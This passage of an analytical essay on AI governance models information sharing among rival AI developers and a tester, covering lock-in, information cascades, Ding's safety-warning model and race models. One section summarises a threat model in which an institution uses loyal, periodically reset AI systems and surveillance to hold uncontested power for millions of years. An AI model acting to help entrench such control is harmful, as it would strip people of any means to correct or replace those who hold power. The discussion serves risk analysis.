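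Not every lead should close. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use closed models to repair systems before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, used different tests and put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Even a lag of that length gives limited protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which an open model built working attacks from Firefox repairs that had been published but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. C wants the gap in evidence between itself and A to close quickly, but it has no reason to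 want A's attack techniques to spread just as quickly. A target for an exchange should therefore specify the kind of information and the recipient.

Institutions can measure their own gaps more directly. For each serious finding, C records the date A made it and the date C learned of it. On average, the number of findings that A knows and C doesn't equals the number A makes per month multiplied by the delay in months. If A makes two a month and C waits four months, C is missing eight. If AI assistance doubles A's output and the reporting deadline stays the same, C is missing sixteen, even though everyone still reports on time.

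### How long a lead could last

In the extreme case, nobody ever closes the gap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument for feasibility rests on five premises, and they say little about whether anyone will build such an institution.

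1. An institution can preserve its goals without loss. Written constitutions leave many cases open, but an AI system that had discussed the goals at length with the founders could judge cases they never foresaw. Error correction and copies in many places would protect it from damage. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid.
2. The institution can build AI systems that pursue those goals. Nobody can yet do this reliably. They expect an easier version of the problem to be enough, since the systems need only human-level ability, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems that were faster to build but harder to control.
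3. The systems keep the same goals as they learn. The institution could reset them often to a tested state, have fresh copies judge difficult cases, and take majority votes. At worst it could forbid any research or philosophy that might change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection, but they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift.
4. No natural disaster destroys it. Widely spread copies would survive local disasters, and machines with nuclear power or stored energy could outlast years of darkness after an asteroid strike.
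5. No opponent overthrows it. The institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, and can run more loyal AI systems than there are people to watch.

An informational advantage has no bearing on error correction or asteroids. It could help with alignment if only one institution learned how to give AI systems reliable goals. It would matter most for the last premise, because surveillance is itself an informational advantage. The institution would know what everyone else was doing while they knew little about it. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. An institution that controlled what people could learn about alternatives would face less of that pressure.

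But the argument starts with dominance and does not show how a lead in knowledge would produce it. A few months' lead becomes uncontested power only if it keeps growing, it turns into economic and military strength, and nobody responds in the meantime. The growth test gives a rough idea of how long governments would have to respond. At a multiplier of 1.08 a quarter, a lead takes nine years to grow sixteenfold, and governments could plausibly notice and react in that time. At 1.5 it takes less than two years, and they might well fail to.

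Early action also matters because this kind of lock-in can happen in stages. A dominant group could invest in staying in power for a few decades, then use that time to secure its position for centuries. Finnveden and colleagues do think some stability is acceptable. They suggest that an institution might be fixed in every respect except for a few accepted ways of changing it, such as voting or moral reflection. An information exchange could likewise make the right to receive warnings hard to repeal while leaving the choice of tests open to revision.

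### How a technology becomes locked in

A technology can become locked in without anyone dominating anyone else. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how a series of sensible choices can lead to this. In its model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half the other, and each picks whichever is worth more to them when they arrive.

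Suppose the technologies are X and Y, two methods of testing models for deception, and the adopters are governing institutions. Each earlier adopter adds 2 units to a method's value, because there are more results to compare with and more trained staff to hire. An institution that prefers Y values it 6 units above X before counting anyone else. It will choose X anyway once

2 × (adopters of X − adopters of Y) > 6

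or in other words once X leads by more than 6 / 2 = 3 adopters. From then on both groups choose X and the lead can only grow. Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if by the toss of a coin, until one method is four ahead. If the other group prefers X just as strongly, this takes 16 arrivals on average.

If neither method starts ahead, each has an even chance of winning. If three institutions choose X before anyone else chooses, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might do through their planned standards body, X's chance of winning rises to 87.5 per cent, even though the method itself is no better.

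Arthur also showed that the worse technology can win when all adopters have the same preferences. In his example, one technology is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. The other is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. After thirty adoptions each, the two would be worth the same, and beyond that the second would be worth more. Nobody adopts the second, however, because each new adopter would get only 4 from it and at least 10 from the first.

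Economists disagree about how often this happens outside the model. The favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived only because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster and found it weak. A favourable wartime study by the US Navy was badly controlled, and a government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argued more generally that history's influence on which technologies people use is troubling only when people could have known of a better alternative and adopted it at a reasonable cost. They argued that such cases are rare in practice, partly because the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its first users.

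Paul David, the economist who had made QWERTY famous, replied that path dependence describes how an outcome comes about, whether or not the outcome was a mistake. The evidence is also lopsided, because a technology that loses early never receives the investment that would show how good it could have become. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy's early choice of them for submarines. Nobody built rival designs in comparable numbers, so it is hard to prove whether one of them would have been better.

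Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a designer should not assume harm merely because everyone uses the same method. Suppose ten institutions all use X, and each gains 18 units from the other nine doing so. An institution that prefers Y would get only 6 units by switching alone, so none switches. If all ten prefer Y, switching together would give each of them 24, so the lock-in leaves each 6 units worse off. If only five prefer Y, switching together would help those five and hurt the other five equally, so the lock-in does no harm on balance. An outsider would see ten institutions using X in both cases.

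The subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is less likely here, because a public testing method usually has no owner who would profit from its spread. The institutions would have to organise the move themselves. If all ten prefer Y and four switch together, each of the other six gains by following, getting 14 units on Y instead of 10 on X. Until they follow, the first four get only 12 units each instead of 18. Agreeing on a common switching date would avoid that loss, but someone would first have to know that Y is better.

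### When sharing itself causes lock-in

The wrong kind of sharing can lead institutions to settle on a method before they have found out which is better. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, both published in 1992, describe how this can happen. An information cascade begins when people have good reason to follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

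Suppose institutions choose in turn between two methods, X and Y. Each runs a private test that identifies the better method two times out of three, and each can see what earlier institutions chose but not their test results. The first follows its own test. The second does too, since a conflicting result leaves the evidence evenly balanced. If both chose X, the third knows of two results favouring X and should choose X even if its own test favours Y. The fourth therefore can't infer the third's result from its choice, so it is in the same position as the third, as is every institution after it.

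The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again. The group therefore ends up in the wrong cascade one time in five, however many institutions join. If 25 institutions pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran a similar game with students, who often followed earlier choices against their own evidence and sometimes reached the wrong answer by doing so.

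Cascades rest on very little evidence, so a single well-publicised result can break one, unless benefits of the kind Arthur described have already made it hard to switch. Publishing test results along with decisions would prevent most cascades, but only if people keep running the tests.

Zollman (2007) simulated that problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Researchers choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses whichever method they think is better, shares the results with connected colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If everyone comes to believe that the new method is worse, nobody uses it again, so no new results can correct them. Zollman found that researchers in a ring, who each saw only two neighbours' results, took longer to agree than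 researchers who saw everyone's results, but agreed on the better method more often.

The standard real example is research on peptic ulcers. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) recount in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that early studies favoured the theory that excess acid caused ulcers, and one influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly stopped. A few dissenters held on to the bacterial theory, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published the evidence that eventually vindicated it. The case shows how a single misleading result can discourage a whole field from looking again, though one case cannot show that looser communication would have helped.

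Suppose five institutions are considering a new test for deception. The old test catches half of all cases. The new one catches 60 per cent, but the institutions know only that it catches either 60 or 40 per cent. Each starts out 60 per cent confident that the new test is the better one, tries it ten times, and gives up on it if that confidence drops below half, which happens if it records four successes or fewer.

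| | Chance that a given institution gives up after one round | Chance that all five give up |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees only its own 10 trials | 17% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| All see the pooled 50 trials | 6% | 6% |

Pooling information makes each institution less likely to be wrong, but when one is wrong the others are too, so none is left to discover the mistake.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this danger arises in fewer cases than Zollman's results suggest. Loosely connected groups did better only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, few trials and a very small difference between the methods. Once any of these grew, fully connected groups did just as well and reached agreement sooner. Similarly, if each institution in the example above ran 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results would mislead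 them all would be less than 1 in 100,000.

Both findings apply to AI governance, but to different parts of it. A tester can repeat an attack on a given program hundreds of times, so there is little reason to withhold those results. Long exercises and rare events are harder to learn from. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 narrow tasks with five attempts each, but it ran a simulated attack on a company network only ten times per model, and it treats comparisons from such exercises as weaker evidence. Judging which method best detects a rare act of sabotage is likely to be even harder, because there may be only a handful of real cases and about a dozen capable testers.

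### Share results, protect independent trials

Keeping institutions ignorant of each other's results would be a poor response to Zollman's simulations, because a delayed warning about a dangerous flaw could do far more harm than premature agreement about test methods. The supply of new evidence about methods that have fallen out of favour needs protection, and institutions can protect it while sharing everything they have found.

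One easy measure is for each institution to run its own test and record its choice before it sees what the others chose. Each choice then adds evidence, and a cascade cannot start among institutions that have all committed in advance. Institutions should publish their test results as well as their choices, so that latecomers can count the separate tests.

A stronger measure is to reserve some trials for the new test regardless of the pooled results. Four of the five institutions could follow the shared evidence while the fifth keeps using the new test for another three rounds. Suppose the first 50 trials produced 24 successes, just too few for the group to keep using the new test. One more round of ten trials by the fifth institution has a 63 per cent chance of making the new test look like the better option again. If the new test is worse, the group has lost one institution's effort for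 three rounds.

The reservation needs an end date. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2010) found that either loose connections or stubborn researchers could keep a group from settling too soon. When he combined the two, disagreement lasted too long and the group did worse. A reservation that lasts three rounds and ends with a review will usually be easier to defend than a permanent minority programme.

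The testers' independence also depends on their tools. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss the worry that scientists who rely on AI will drift towards the questions AI handles best. Five testers who all use the same model to grade their results may share its blind spots, and if they do, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than five separate opinions. The reserved trials, at least, should use a different grader.

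The fifth institution uses its staff and computing time to work on the method that the evidence currently disfavours. If that method turns out to be right, the other four benefit just as much, so each institution would rather another did the work. They could share the burden by taking turns or through a common fund, but they need to set up either arrangement before the results come in, because afterwards every institution will have a good excuse to stop contributing.

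## Predict who will stay silent

A developer that reports a danger bears any loss from reporting alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Before A reports that its unreleased model can break into common software, it has to weigh the benefit of having software makers repair the flaws against the loss if B learns something useful from the report. A may also hope that somebody else will report the flaws, since it would then benefit from the repairs without the risk of helping B.

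### Waiting for someone else to report

Institutions that are not rivals may still withhold information if they hope to benefit from what others share without contributing. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that agree to share security information. They excluded rivalry by assuming that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of protection for less money, but each does even better by using the other's information and withholding its own. Without some further incentive, the agreement breaks down.

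A danger can be more likely to go unreported when more institutions know of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institution loses 2 points by reporting a flaw, and every institution gains 5 points once anyone has reported it. An institution that reports ends up with 3 points. One that waits gets 5 if another institution reports and nothing otherwise, so it is willing to wait if it thinks the chance of another report is at least 60 per cent. If two institutions know of the flaw and behave alike, each reports 60 per cent of the time, and there is a 16 per cent chance that neither does. If ten know, each reports only about 10 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 36 per cent. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

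Penalties for silence help less than expected. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) describes work by Laube and Böhme on laws that require firms to report security breaches. An auditor who finds an unreported breach often cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it, which can make it hard to impose penalties large enough for the law to do any good.

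Free-riding therefore mostly explains silence about problems that many institutions can see, such as a flaw in a shared software library. It explains less about why A would stay silent about its finding, because nobody else has A's model and A is mainly worried about B.

### What a rival can do with a hint

A rumour can be enough to prompt a rival to act, as it was for OpenAI with the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems before a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open problems, and its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, about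 88 hours after the first of them started.

OpenAI says that the rumour and a jump in its own model's performance prompted the attempt. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI might have had more help than the rumour. He asked whether it had trained the model on the drafts he had entered into its coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer his question about training. Either way, news of a rival's success was worth acting on within about a day.

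A mathematical proof gave OpenAI no reason to hesitate. A safety warning is different because B learns from it both that A may be ahead and that going faster is dangerous.

### Ding's model of a safety warning

Ding's model, from November 2026, puts these two messages together. It runs in four steps:

1. A tests its system and learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether it has passed an important research milestone, which makes it "advanced", and what a report would cost in checking, redaction and coordination. B knows none of this.
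2. If A has evidence, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. If it has none, it can only stay silent.
3. Defenders respond to a warning by repairing software or tightening access, which makes an accident less likely.
4. B sees whether A has issued a warning. It then keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

The example below uses these values:

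| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How probable B must think it that A is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.4 |
| K_H | A's loss if B accelerates and A is advanced | 2 |
| K_L | A's loss if B accelerates and A is not advanced | 1 |
| k | A's cost of reporting, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to C | C = 10 |
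| b | A's benefit from reporting, before costs and losses | 1.4, then 2.1 |
| x | Probability that B accelerates after a warning | To be found |

The threshold u depends on B's gains and losses. Suppose accelerating earns B 15 if A is advanced, because there is a valuable market to contest, and nothing if A is not. Suppose that by accelerating B also loses 3 through spending and ordinary risk, and another 3 once it knows that the hazard is real. B then accelerates only if the probability that A is advanced is at least 6/15 = 0.4. Without a warning, B keeps to its schedule because, by assumption, accelerating would bring no net gain on average.

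A warns if its benefit exceeds its reporting cost plus the loss it expects from B. The share of dangerous findings that developers report is therefore

advanced developers: (b − K_H x) / C

other developers: (b − K_L x) / C

More advanced developers report less often whenever B might accelerate, because they have more to lose. A developer well ahead may stay silent even when one far behind, with the same evidence and the same burden of reporting, would report.

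B takes this into account. Set b at 1.4 and suppose B never accelerated. Both kinds of developer would then report equally often, 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced developers, and B would want to accelerate every time. If it did, no advanced developer would warn, and B would have no reason to accelerate. The only stable outcome lies between these extremes, where exactly 40 per cent of warnings come from advanced developers and B is indifferent:

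0.6(b − 2x) / [0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)] = 0.4

This gives x = b / 2.8. Ding's general formula for the number on the bottom is

b† = K_H + (1 − q) u (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + 0.16 / 0.2 = 2.8

B accelerates after every warning if b is at least b†, and never does if q is no greater than u. Between these cases, x is easiest to read as A's uncertainty about how B will react, since laboratories don't set their training schedules at random.

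### What a subsidy changes

At a benefit of 1.4, B accelerates after half of all warnings. Of 10,000 dangerous findings, advanced developers have 6,000 and report 4 per cent of them. Others have the remaining 4,000 and report 9 per cent. That makes 240 + 360 = 600 warnings, 300 of which lead B to accelerate.

Now suppose C offers a reward that raises the benefit to 2.1. If B still accelerated only half the time, advanced developers would send about 51 per cent of warnings, and B would want to accelerate more. As B accelerates more often, some advanced developers stop reporting again, until B accelerates after three quarters of warnings. Advanced developers then report 6 per cent of their findings, which gives 360 warnings, and the others report 13.5 per cent, which gives 540. B accelerates after 675 of these 900 warnings.

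Warnings have risen by half, while warnings followed by acceleration have risen to 2.25 times their earlier number. B still believes there is a 0.4 probability that a developer that warns is advanced. An official who judged the subsidy by the number of warnings, their accuracy and the mix of developers sending them would see only an improvement.

Whether the subsidy makes people safer depends on the size of two effects. In Ding's own numerical example, the defenders' response to a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's acceleration adds 4. A loses 25 if an accident happens, so the repairs alone are worth 0.03 × 25 = 0.75 to it, and any outside reward comes on top. Those figures, combined with the values above, give the following results for every 10,000 dangerous findings:

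| Outside reward | Total benefit b | Warnings | Followed by acceleration | Accidents avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 321 | 86 | 6.2 |
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 450 | 169 | 6.8 |
| 0.65 | 1.40 | 600 | 300 | 6.0 |
| 1.35 | 2.10 | 900 | 675 | 0 |

A small reward helps, because A doesn't count the harm that an accident does to others and so warns too seldom. Beyond 0.30, the extra acceleration does more harm than the extra repairs prevent. At 1.35, people are only as safe as they would be if nobody could warn, and any larger reward leaves them less safe. If A itself bore enough of the harm from an accident, the best reward would be zero.

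The top row reflects a general result. When A's only return from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt A too, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk, even if they prompt B to accelerate. Reporting uses A's resources and weakens its competitive position, so A would report only if it expected the repairs to outweigh the added danger. The reduction is not guaranteed if A has another motive, such as publicity or legal protection. If a warning also works as marketing, as OpenAI's chief executive suggested of Anthropic's in April, a company's decision to issue it no longer shows that it made anyone safer. The guarantee can also fail if the repairs protect A's customers while B's acceleration endangers people whose losses A ignores.

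Without a reward, every developer staying silent is also an equilibrium if B would take any warning as proof that its sender is advanced, and would then certainly accelerate. Even a developer that isn't advanced would lose 1 if B accelerated, which is more than the benefit of 0.75. Ding argues that B shouldn't draw that conclusion from a warning, because developers that are behind have more to gain from breaking the silence. A new reporting scheme may still struggle to get its first report.

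### A channel the rival cannot see

Suppose A can report to C and the software makers in confidence. If this were the only channel, never leaked and carried the same benefit of 1.4, A would not have to worry about B's reaction and would report whenever its cost was below 1.4. There would be 1,400 reports instead of 600, and no acceleration. But a confidential report may reach fewer defenders, and if it reaches too few, public warnings are safer despite B's reaction.

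Developers can often choose between a public and a confidential report. Suppose a confidential report cuts the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, and C gives the same reward of 0.65 for either kind. The confidential report is then worth 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15 to A, which is 0.25 less than a public one. An advanced developer will go public only if the loss it expects from B is at most 0.25. Since it loses 2 when B accelerates, advanced developers will abandon the public channel if B accelerates after more than 0.25 / 2 = 12.5 per cent of public warnings.

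In this equilibrium, advanced developers use both channels, while the others report only in public. There are 850 public warnings and 350 confidential reports. About 106 of the public warnings lead to acceleration, and developers and defenders together avoid about 28 accidents instead of 6. Ding's own example shows a similar improvement: the share of public warnings that lead to acceleration falls from 61 to 8 per cent, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. In both cases, B's belief about the sender of a public warning doesn't change.

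Confidentiality matters even more if reporting is compulsory. Under a law that made developers publish every dangerous finding, B would know that 60 per cent came from advanced developers and would accelerate every time. With the same numbers, 10,000 published findings would cause 100 extra accidents. Reporting the same findings in confidence would prevent 200 accidents, provided that developers ran the same tests as before. They might skip some tests to avoid having findings to report.

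Real channels are seldom as confidential as Ding's. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. This protected the evidence, but METR still published its conclusion about Anthropic's pace. Ding's channel would hide that kind of news from B.

### Which assumptions carry the results

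The model's conclusions do not all depend on the same assumptions, so some would survive better than others in practice:

- **Advanced developers withhold more** because a rival's acceleration costs them more. This requires a lead that B could still overcome. If A's lead were unbeatable, news of it would discourage B, and advanced developers would have more reason to speak.
- **Rewards increase both warnings and acceleration** for a wide range of reporting costs. The costs need not be equally likely to fall anywhere up to a maximum, as they are in the example.
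- **B's belief stays at exactly 0.4** only if every possible rival has the same threshold. If rivals' costs differ, a higher reward raises the belief a little, though by less than it would if rivals did not react.
- **Unrewarded warnings reduce accidents** whatever the spread of reporting costs, but A must share in the accident and have no other reason to warn.

The model also includes only one developer, one rival and one decision, and nobody has tested it against a record of actual warnings. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cyber tools, but the programme had been running since February and may have been purely defensive. The direction of the model's effects is therefore more useful to a designer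 than its numbers.

### When rivals need each other's next idea

In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein modelled a conversation in which, unlike in Ding's model, A gets something back from B. Two competitors take turns contributing ideas for making a product more cheaply. Each can think of the next idea only after hearing an honest description of the last one, and then succeeds with probability p. Each new idea is worth a fraction β of the one before. The competitors share a fraction θ of their customers.

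Suppose A has just had an idea worth v per customer. If it keeps quiet, it has an advantage over B worth θv among the customers they share, but the conversation ends. If it speaks, it loses that advantage and may get further ideas back, with an expected value of

v × (pβ + p²β² + …) = v × pβ / (1 − pβ)

A profits from those only among the remaining 1 − θ of its customers, since B will have them too. Speaking is better when (1 − θ) × pβ / (1 − pβ) is at least θ, which simplifies to

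pβ ≥ θ

If p is 0.5 and β is 0.95, A will talk honestly to any rival with whom it shares up to 47.5 per cent of its customers. But if B could have its next idea without A's help, the honest conversation would end, because A could mislead B without losing anything.

Two developers improving a test for deception may be in Stein's position, since each can build on the other's latest version. A warning about a dangerous capability is usually different, because once A has warned B, B may have nothing to offer that A needs. Sharing both kinds of information in one exchange could give A more reason to keep talking, because A would then lose B's help with the tests if it stayed silent about dangers.

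Stein's model also predicts that the best-developed ideas will stay among the few firms that produced them. Suppose B finishes talking to A and considers telling a third competitor. B would have to hand over everything it has learned in the hope of getting one more idea. With the same p and β and a tenth of customers shared between neighbours, B will pass on a set of six ideas but keep a set of seven to itself. An honest exchange between two leading laboratories could therefore give them a lasting advantage over everyone else.

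### What economists found about rival firms

Ordinary competitors sometimes share information even without this kind of mutual help. Economists in the 1980s studied whether firms would agree to reveal what they knew about their market before competing in it. They found that it depended on how the firms competed and what they were unsure of. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) found that firms choosing how much to produce would not reveal what they knew about uncertain demand. *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1985) showed that two firms selling similar products would share that information if they competed on price instead. *Information Transmission* (Gal-Or, 1986) found that both results reverse when each firm is unsure of the other's costs.

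| | Firms compete on quantity | Firms compete on price |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain demand, common to both** | Conceal | Share |
| **Uncertain costs, separate for each firm** | Share | Conceal |

Information from A may help its rival, B, judge its own prospects or predict what A will do. If A and B both choose how much to produce and A reveals that demand is high, B produces more and takes some of A's sales. If A reveals that its costs are low, B expects A to produce a lot and cuts back, which benefits A.

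Raith (1996) brought nearly all these models into a single framework. As Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain, it showed that the contrast between demand and costs was partly misleading. What matters more is whether firms are unsure about the same thing and how accurately each already knows its own position. Their survey also separates one-sided disclosure from an exchange in which a firm that tells nothing learns nothing. Firms that would never disclose alone may join such an exchange if their products differ enough. When the uncertainty is common to all, n firms gain from pooling if

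ε / δ < 2 / (n + 1)

where ε / δ measures how closely their products compete, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The limit is about 0.67 for two firms and 0.33 for five, so a larger group will pool only if its members compete less directly.

These results may not carry over fully to AI, because the models concern sales forecasts and production costs, not hazards, and no one in them can copy a rival's method. They still suggest that whether competitors will share depends on the kind of information. An institution may be willing to tell a rival about its own plans but conceal what it knows about a market they both want, or the reverse.

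Most of these models assume that firms choose a sharing policy before they know what they will learn, but Ding's A chooses afterwards. Firms may still disclose at that stage if everyone knows they have the information, because silence then looks like bad news and even firms with middling results prefer to speak. Currarini and Feri note that this pressure can fail when outsiders don't know whether a firm has the information. A can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for a developer with nothing to report. A promise to share, made before the test, removes that option, and A may find it easier to make while it doesn't yet know whether it will be the developer with most to lose.

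### A checklist for A, B and C

**Developer A**

- Before running a test, decide who will hear of a dangerous result and by when.
- Estimate the loss if B brought its next training run forward, once for a public warning and once for a confidential report.
- If others probably know of the same flaw, agree on who will report it and set a date after which anyone may.

**Developer B**

- Allow for withholding when judging A's progress from a warning, and include the confirmed hazard in the cost of accelerating.
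- Identify the problems on which A needs B's next contribution, and offer to exchange ideas there first.

**Tester C**

- Ask for a confidential log of every evaluation, including those that produced no warning, so that withheld findings show up.
- Reward confidential and public reports equally, and check whether the confidential ones reach the people who must make the repairs.
- After each warning, compare what rivals do with the schedules they already had, and count separately any moves that only help defenders.

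## Work out what sharing does to a technology race

In Ding's model, B makes one decision after one warning. A race between developers goes on for years, and during that time B can learn three different things from A:

- **How far ahead A is.** This affects how much B expects to gain by cutting corners. B may give up if the gap is wide and sprint if it is narrow.
- **How dangerous the technology is.** This affects what B stands to lose by racing, whoever is in front.
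- **How to build it.** This changes the gap itself.

### Knowing who is ahead

The best-known warning against openness comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
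3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

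| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams skimp on safety and strong teams can be careful, so the winner is likely to be risky only if both teams are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader skimps on safety whenever its rival is close behind, however strong the two are. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, capped at 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

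The bottom row is an exception that summaries of the paper often leave out. When enmity is low and capability matters much less than risk-taking, teams are safer if they know each other's position. The first column matters less in practice, because developers test their own models and can't easily avoid knowing roughly how good those models are.

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score wins even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

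e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, and a 98 per cent chance if m is 20.

Sharing information about capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, states were safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own until decisiveness (m) passed about 6, after which the reverse was true. As in Armstrong's model, they were never worse off knowing neither their own capabilities nor each other's.

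Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the US was far behind, and the US built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable figures could have prevented much of that build-up. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957. The launch publicly proved that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead, and the US sped up a satellite programme it had given low priority. These cases don't test the model, though, and the missile race began with a false boast, which is worse than simple secrecy.

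Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the research was much more secret. If AI follows the same pattern, comparing capabilities is safest while nobody is sure which approach will work, and becomes riskier once every developer is scaling up the same method and a small lead could settle the outcome.

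### Learning about the danger, or the method

Nobody in either model can discover that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as states come to believe that losing control of a superintelligent AI would do more harm. In its model, each of two states either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins.

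A simplified version with invented odds shows the effect. Two equal states each win half the time if they make the same choice, and a state that races against a paused rival wins 70 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth

0.7 × 0.85 − 0.7 × 0.15 × C = 0.595 − 0.105C

so pausing is better once C exceeds about 0.9. If the rival races, the same comparison favours pausing only once C exceeds about 2.8. Below 0.9, both states race. Above 2.8, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.

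Evidence of danger can therefore make both sides willing to stop a race that nobody could otherwise stop, but only if it reaches both of them. Roussel and colleagues also found conditions in which the state in front pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. The same could happen if only A saw the evidence. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control, but they rely largely on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments believe.

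Know-how works differently, because it makes B more capable whatever B believes. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so giving it the know-how could add a second source of accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a further risk when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each side then takes less care, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

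Sharing a method can also reveal how strong the sharer is. Jansen (2026), in *Share to Scare*, modelled firms that can give an efficient technology to a competitor. The competitor becomes tougher by imitating the technology, but also learns that the sharing firm is stronger than expected. In equilibrium, at most one firm shares, and the incentive to be the only one sharing is strongest for moderately efficient technologies. Jansen's firms compete only for profit, though, and face no disaster that would harm them all.

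### When rivals can respond

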